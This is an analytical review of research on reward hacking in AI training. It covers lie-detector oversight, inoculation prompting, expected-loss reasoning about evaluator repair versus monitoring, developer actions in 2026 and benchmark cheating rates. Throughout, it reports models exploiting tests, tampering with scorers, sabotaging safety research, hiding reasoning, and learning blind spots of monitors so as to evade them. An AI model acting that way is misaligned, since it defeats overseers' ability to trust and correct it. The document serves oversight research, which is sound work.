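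Real audits would probably be harder. This model's knowledge came from a few documents that stated it outright, whereas a frontier model could piece together knowledge of its graders from many scattered sources. The comparison between teams is rough because there were only four, and they differed in size and experience. Unlike the ablation experiment in the coding study, an audit doesn't change the model, so its value depends on what the developer does with the findings.

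### Lie detectors in preference learning

A lie detector is a probe that checks a model's activations for signs of deception. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used one to decide which answers need expensive checking. Their detector reads the original model's activations for each answer while the developer is collecting preference labels. A careful evaluator scores the answers the detector flags, and a cheaper one, which plausible lies can fool, scores the rest. A reward model learns from these preferences, and the policy then trains against the reward model. The detector is not used during policy training.

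In the experiments, the researchers simulated both evaluators. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. If R_t and R_d are the scores of a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, the label favours the truthful one with probability

exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d))

The label therefore favours a lie over the truth about 73% of the time when the detector misses the lie, but only 12% of the time when the detector catches it. On average, the labels would favour the truth once the detector caught 38% of lies. But a reward model can learn to distinguish the lies that escape detection from those that don't, and training can then still favour the ones that escape. The detector has to catch far more than 38% of lies so that the reward model sees few that escape.

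With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained policy's answers for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. A version that skips careful checking and scores every flagged answer low did about as well when the detector caught at least 90% of lies.

The improvement with size is encouraging, but it is not entirely due to the detector. When the detector missed more lies, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap evaluator's preference for undetected lies, which by itself would have made larger policies more deceptive. This effect was offset because the larger policies lied less before reinforcement learning began, and an adjustable KL penalty kept them close to that starting point, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. The result therefore depends partly on limited optimization.

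The detector also needs training data that resemble the task. When the researchers trained it on a different dataset and set it to catch 90% of lies, the versions that read the activations of Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. A developer would then have to do a lot of unnecessary checking. The study also left out models that reason in writing, and every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, which is rarely the case in real preference data.

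A lie detector depends on the model representing its answer as false, which is different from predicting what the evaluator will accept. It could catch a policy that lies from habit without considering a grader. But it would not detect a lie if a model wrote the divide-by-four function and represented it as correct. The coding model in Beigi and colleagues' study mistook most exploits for correct solutions early in training, so a lie detector would probably have found little at that stage.

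### Inoculation prompting

Training can also change what a policy learns from its exploits. Learning to exploit tests in training can lead to much worse behaviour, as it did in Hacker-Opus. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploitation is acceptable, or even ask for it, and remove this prompt before deployment. The idea is that a model that exploits its tests against its instructions may start breaking rules in general, while a model with permission has less reason to.

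In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to the summary of that work in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tests also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still exploited the tests but did not develop this wider misalignment. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation prevented it most reliably.

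Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that the model could pass only by exploiting them. They then measured misalignment in unrelated settings, for example by giving the model a chance to frame a colleague. Models that had learned to exploit the tests without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher scores mean more misalignment. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit anything.

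They also tried to give the model the same message in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented exploitation as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to describe exploitation favourably and defended this view when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models without any inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55. Marks and colleagues had successfully used documents to teach a model something new. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents work less well for overriding an existing association, such as the one between exploitation and bad character. A model's stated view of exploitation may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from exploiting its tests.

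Golechha and colleagues partly reproduced Anthropic's results with open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their models learned to exploit the tests in most settings, but became misaligned much less consistently. When they compared six prompts on the smallest model, misalignment on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because they ran each prompt only once and most of their models showed little misalignment to prevent.

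### What inoculation does to the exploits themselves

Developers also want the exploits to stop once the prompt is gone. The best results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three models on programs that passed the tests by storing the expected answers. Without inoculation, the models stored the answers on 87% to 98.5% of new problems. Adding an inoculation prompt and some clean examples to the training reduced this to about 5%.

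Results varied in other experiments. Khalifa and colleagues found that two small models exploited a flaw nearly every time with the prompt and almost never without it. But for the coding model trained by reinforcement learning in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, inoculation left the exploitation rate between 23% and 45%, depending on the system prompt. In the earlier benchmark of penalties and screening, inoculation gave modest protection that differed greatly between runs.

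The difference may arise partly because the policy generates its own examples in reinforcement learning, whereas a fixed set of examples does not change with the prompt. A prompt that permits exploitation makes the policy more likely to exploit, so it encounters more exploits that training can reinforce. In the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to exploit its tests soonest when the prompts encouraged it to.

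Inoculation can work on a policy that acts purely from habit, because it ties the behaviour to a prompt that will later be absent. Africa and Holmes cite research that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. But tying a behaviour to a prompt does not remove it. In Africa and Holmes's main experiments, which used other kinds of harmful training data, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when the training prompt reappeared. This matters in practice because Anthropic used inoculation in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

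Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with an invented token, which they taught to the model beforehand and deleted from its vocabulary before use. The English prompt then brought back misalignment in at most 8% of answers. The method also worked on examples of reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis indicates that the behaviour remains in the model and is only harder to elicit. A competing method confines the behaviour to separate parameters and then deletes them. It suppressed the behaviour more thoroughly, but in two of the three models it also removed more of what the researchers wanted to keep.

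*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method in which developers label training data with the kind of evaluation that produced the feedback. The model can then learn how behaviour under weak oversight differs from behaviour under stronger oversight, and developers can ask for the latter. Unlike inoculation, which tries to cut the link between flawed feedback and later behaviour, this method keeps the link and uses it. To work as intended, it needs a policy that can predict what a stricter evaluator would accept, so developers would be improving the policy through the same ability that makes it harder to oversee. So far the evidence consists of two small experiments, designed only to show that such labels can steer a model's behaviour.

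## Choosing oversight when it is unclear where the knowledge sits

Suppose that partway through a training run, a developer finds a coding model exploiting its tests. The developer could check whether the model is acting from habit by asking it to predict the test results or by changing what it believes about its grader. But these experiments take time and can mislead, and further training may reinforce the exploits while they run. The developer therefore has to respond while the cause is still uncertain. The standard method in decision theory is to list the possible cases, estimate what each response would lose in each case, and choose the response with the lowest average loss.

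### What each measure loses in each case

Knowledge of an evaluator's weaknesses may sit in the optimization process, in the policy, or in both. It sits in both if, for example, a model has fixed habits on familiar tasks and predicts how a grader will score unfamiliar ones. The table gives the main loss to expect from each measure.

| Measure | Only in the optimization process | Only in the policy | In both |
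|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the evaluator's known flaws | Training may select another exploit | The policy can look for the remaining flaws | Old habits fade, but the policy can still look for flaws |
| Install a complete check | Little beyond the cost of building it | The ability can survive and matter again under a weaker evaluator | Habits fade, but the ability can survive |
| Add a KL penalty | Exploits that were already common get through | Exploits get through if the reference model already reasons about graders | Both kinds can get through |
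| Monitor, without using the verdicts as reward | Running costs, and few clues in the written reasoning | Running costs, and whatever the policy conceals | Running costs, and some missed exploits of each kind |
| Penalize whatever the monitor flags | Training favours exploits that the monitor misses | The policy may also learn to predict the monitor | Both problems at once |

Some measures help wherever the knowledge sits. A person who reads a random sample of programs can find exploits whatever their origin, and a complete check gives them no reward. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also works, because it removes whatever the model has learned since then.

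However, the developer has to go back far enough. In the run that Beigi and colleagues studied, the ability to predict a flawed evaluator appeared more than 100 steps before sustained exploitation began, so a checkpoint from just before the exploitation would have kept much of that ability.

Each of the other measures helps mainly in one case. Varying the grader's criteria to make them harder to guess matters most if the policy is trying to guess them. Labelling training data with the kind of evaluation behind it also depends on the policy being able to predict evaluators. A KL penalty is most useful against very rare exploits, which are more likely to come from habit than from a model that already reasons about graders.

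Penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a policy to avoid the monitor. Selection alone can cause this, so it is a risk wherever the knowledge sits, but it does the most harm when the knowledge is in the policy, because the policy's written reasoning is most informative then. Publishing each patch where the policy can read it is harmless if the policy acts from habit, but could help a policy that plans around its evaluator.

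### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has enough staff for only one measure over the next month. Repairing the evaluator results in a loss of 1 if the knowledge is only in the optimization process, but 10 if it is in the policy, because the policy then continues to exploit the remaining flaws. Monitoring results in a loss of 4 in both cases, mostly from running costs and false alarms. The example treats knowledge in both places as knowledge in the policy, since the repair would leave the policy's predictions intact.

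If p is the probability that the knowledge is in the policy, the expected losses are

repair: 1 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 1 + 9p

monitoring: 4

Repair and monitoring have the same average loss when p is one third. Repair is better when p is lower, and monitoring is better when p is higher. When p is 30%, for example, repair loses 3.7 on average, slightly less than monitoring.

Such a narrow margin depends heavily on the estimates. For example, the figure of 1 for repair may be too low for a model that uses many tools. Wang and Huang prove that an evaluator covers a shrinking share of what matters as the number of tools T grows, unless spending on evaluation keeps up with the square of T. The reason is that tools can go wrong in combination as well as singly. If a fraction α of all pairs interact, the number of things to check is at least

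T + α × T(T − 1)/2

With α at 0.1, there are 14.5 problems for 10 tools and 595 for 100 tools. A developer who wrote one check per tool would cover at most 69% of the problems with 10 tools and 17% with 100. If the unchecked problems raised repair's loss to 3 when the model acts from habit, monitoring would be better at any probability above one in seven.

### What a test is worth

Now suppose the developer can first run a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the knowledge is in the policy. Among 1,000 such situations, the knowledge would be in the policy in 300, and the test would correctly identify 240 of these. It would also wrongly indicate the policy in 140 of the other 700.

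When the test points to the policy, the probability that it is right is therefore 240/380, or 63%, and the developer should monitor. When it points to the optimization process, the probability that the knowledge is in the policy falls to 60/620, or about 10%, and the developer should repair. The average loss is

(380 × 4 + 560 × 1 + 60 × 10) / 1,000 ≈ 2.7

The test reduces the expected loss from 3.7 to 2.7, so it is worth running if running it adds a loss of less than 1. A perfect test would reduce the expected loss to 1.9.

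A test no better than chance is no use, because it leaves the probability at 30% whatever its result. In this example, even a test that is right 53% of the time is no use, because a result pointing to the policy would raise the probability to just under one third, and the developer would still choose repair.

For this reason, developers should keep some tests out of training. Suppose a developer rewards the policy for passing the test until the test points to the policy 20% of the time, wherever the knowledge sits. The test then carries no information, and a developer who kept following its results would lose about 3.8 on average, slightly more than with no test. After a reassuring result, the developer would also put the probability that the knowledge sits in the policy at 10%, when it was still 30%.

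### From the first audit to the final decision

Given these calculations, the developer can start before training by measuring how often the policy produces each known exploit and how often the evaluator accepts it. AI agents can help find exploits that nobody has listed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and built a system in which coding agents audit benchmarks for these flaws.

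An audit can miss rare exploits. Sampling responses to the same tasks with and without a mention of the grader would give a first indication of how much the exploits depend on guesses about the grader.

During training, the developer should test checkpoints often. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the combined score for the three abilities gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained exploitation. Checks every 20 steps would have left at least 20 steps to respond, but checks every 50 steps might have come too late.

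The developer also needs one evaluator and one monitor that never affect the reward and that work differently from the ones used in training. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that, in programming, an AI judge was very good at detecting clear-cut exploits and held-out tests added little. But policies trained against one AI judge can deceive others, so a person should also read some of the outputs. The developer can also plant loopholes and have a simple program detect each time the model uses one.

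Even a monitor that never affects the reward can put pressure on the policy if the developer keeps restarting training until a run passes. Suppose 95% of runs produce a model that exploits its tests, and the monitor catches 90% of these models and passes every honest one. For every 1,000 runs, 50 honest models and 95 dishonest ones would pass, so about two-thirds of the passing models would be dishonest. Restarting therefore makes sense only if the developer also changes whatever caused the problem. A second monitor should also check the final model.

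Finally, the developer should decide in advance which results will change the plan, because reviewers can wrongly dismiss warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning), but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A plan for the coding model might look like this, with illustrative thresholds.

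| Result | Change of plan |
|---|---|
| In the audit, an exploit would earn more than one reward per step | Repair the evaluator before training starts |
| The reward rises over two checks while the reserved evaluator's score falls | Stop and return to a checkpoint from before the abilities appeared |
| The model predicts its evaluator's mistakes well but rarely exploits them | Move staff from repair to monitoring |
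| Exploitation moves to another flaw within 20 steps of a repair | Replace the evaluator instead of patching it again |
| The reserved monitor finds exploits that the training monitor misses | Stop using the training monitor's verdicts as reward |

### Whether to assume the worse case

A more cautious developer could ignore the probabilities and choose the measure with the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, the loss is never more than 4 with monitoring but can reach 10 with repair, so this developer would always choose monitoring. If the probability that the knowledge is in the policy is 30%, the average loss is only 0.3 higher with monitoring than with repair. At 5%, it is about 2.6 higher.

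Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued for caution in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) calls the existing fixes "promising but partial" and says that developers may need to slow down or stop. According to the published introduction to the lectures, his underlying argument is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

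The first part of that argument places the knowledge in the policy. The second part could be true wherever the knowledge sits, because selection can also favour cheating that is harder to detect.

One of the Anthropic researchers who worked on Hacker-Opus is similarly cautious and expects reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter. The researcher recommends searching training environments for flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from exploits that these checks miss. A developer could do this without first working out where the knowledge sits.

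OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is closer to the view that measures should follow evidence. It describes safety as a science in which developers learn from releasing systems gradually, not only from theoretical principles. But it also recommends several layers of safeguards, so it doesn't propose waiting for evidence before adding protection.

Caution takes resources too, which is a good argument for following the evidence. If the exploits are habits, a team that spends its time looking for strategic reasoning may leave the flawed tests in place, and training will continue to reward the exploits. Worst-case reasoning also has no obvious stopping point, since a developer can always imagine a policy that conceals more.

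However, the evidence may be least reliable when the danger is greatest, because a policy that knows about its evaluator may also distort the test. Suppose the test in the example still gives the right answer 80% of the time when the model acts from habit, but only 50% of the time when the knowledge is in the policy. The expected loss would then be 3.2 instead of 2.7, so the test would lose about half its value.

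The choice between the two views depends mostly on how bad the worse case would be. If repair loses L when the knowledge is in the policy, monitoring is better whenever the probability is above

3 / (L − 1)

When L is 10, this threshold is one third. When L is 100, it is only 3%. Starting from 30%, a reassuring result from the 80% test still leaves the probability of the worse case at about 10%, so the test can't change the choice, and assuming the worse case has the lower expected loss. The test would have to be right more than 93% of the time before a reassuring result could justify relying on repair.

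Christiano thinks the possible losses are extremely large, and says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano had estimated in September a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. Christiano describes such numbers as subjective. They are also probabilities of a catastrophe rather than of a model predicting its evaluator, so a developer can't use them as p.

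Wang and Huang suggest another way L could grow. They conjecture that above some level of capability, AI systems start degrading the evaluation itself as well as exploiting its gaps. They support this with only a partial formal analysis, but if it is right, more capable models would both raise the loss and make the tests less accurate.

For a small research model in a sealed environment, L is probably modest, and a developer can reasonably choose oversight measures based on tests of where the knowledge sits. For a frontier model that can act on outside systems, current tests are probably not accurate enough to justify relying on repair alone.

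### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept adding caveats to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty.

Anthropic attributes the notes to a habit the model carried over from other tasks, whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model could also have come to assume that there was a hidden grader. The remedy did not depend on which explanation was right. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

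By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. This large-scale audit of evaluators came after some of those environments had already been used to train models.

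Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. It has since added technical safeguards against this. After the security incidents that summer, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, consistent with the principle that some monitors should not be part of the reward.

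OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. In effect, OpenAI assumes something close to the worse case at first and gives evidence more weight later. During training, it also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

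OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring as a series of layers, with activation probes first, then AI reviewers and investigators, and finally people. Such monitoring may have to continue after training, because a policy can also learn about an evaluator during use, when there may be no training run to repair. OpenAI has reported that a model working on a long task can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions, and has responded by monitoring whole sequences of actions.

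Test results have already changed OpenAI's plans. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," its head of safety systems told NPR (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it announced the delay, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

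OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company counts signs of misalignment at successive training steps and uses the counts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It does not give the level at which a run would stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether a decision followed a rule set in advance or a judgement made under pressure to release the model.

Independent assessors may help when it is unclear where the knowledge sits. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four organizations and offered them access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions (listed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One claim is that training gave models no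 incentive to do this, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. The first is about the optimization process and the second about the policy, so the assessment could provide evidence about both.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week review that will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

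### Why a low exploitation rate does not settle the question

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan released results from a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

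| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are important to anyone choosing a model for unsupervised work. Even the low rates matter, because agents get many opportunities to cheat. If each opportunity were independent, an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 88%.

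The rates also depend on what opportunities to cheat a test offers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains to imitate longer jobs, while the UK AI Security Institute measures cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026). The table covers different models, so comparing its rates with these can't show whether one test tempts models to cheat more than the other.

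An average can also hide which scenarios the cheating happens in. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same 0.8% score as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern might suggest a narrow habit. Results for each scenario would be better evidence of the cause, especially if the grader were more visible in some scenarios than in others.

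The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows most clearly why a developer can't tell from a low exploitation rate where the knowledge sits. The copies trained with gold and random rewards had similar exploitation rates, but the gold-reward copy retained far more knowledge of how flawed evaluators fail.

A policy may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial. According to the OpenAI system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model with the lowest rate in the table showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model recognized Gray Swan's scenarios.

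Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

A high rate of cheating does not show where the knowledge sits either. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that exploited scoring code showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. So they had not misunderstood the task, but a model can know what users want without predicting what a grader will accept. It could cheat out of a habit that training had rewarded.

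In the worked example, a low exploitation rate would change the 30% probability only if low rates were more common in one case than in the other. Developers could check this by measuring exploitation in models whose training history they know, such as copies trained with and without a flawed evaluator, and running the tests of location on the same models.
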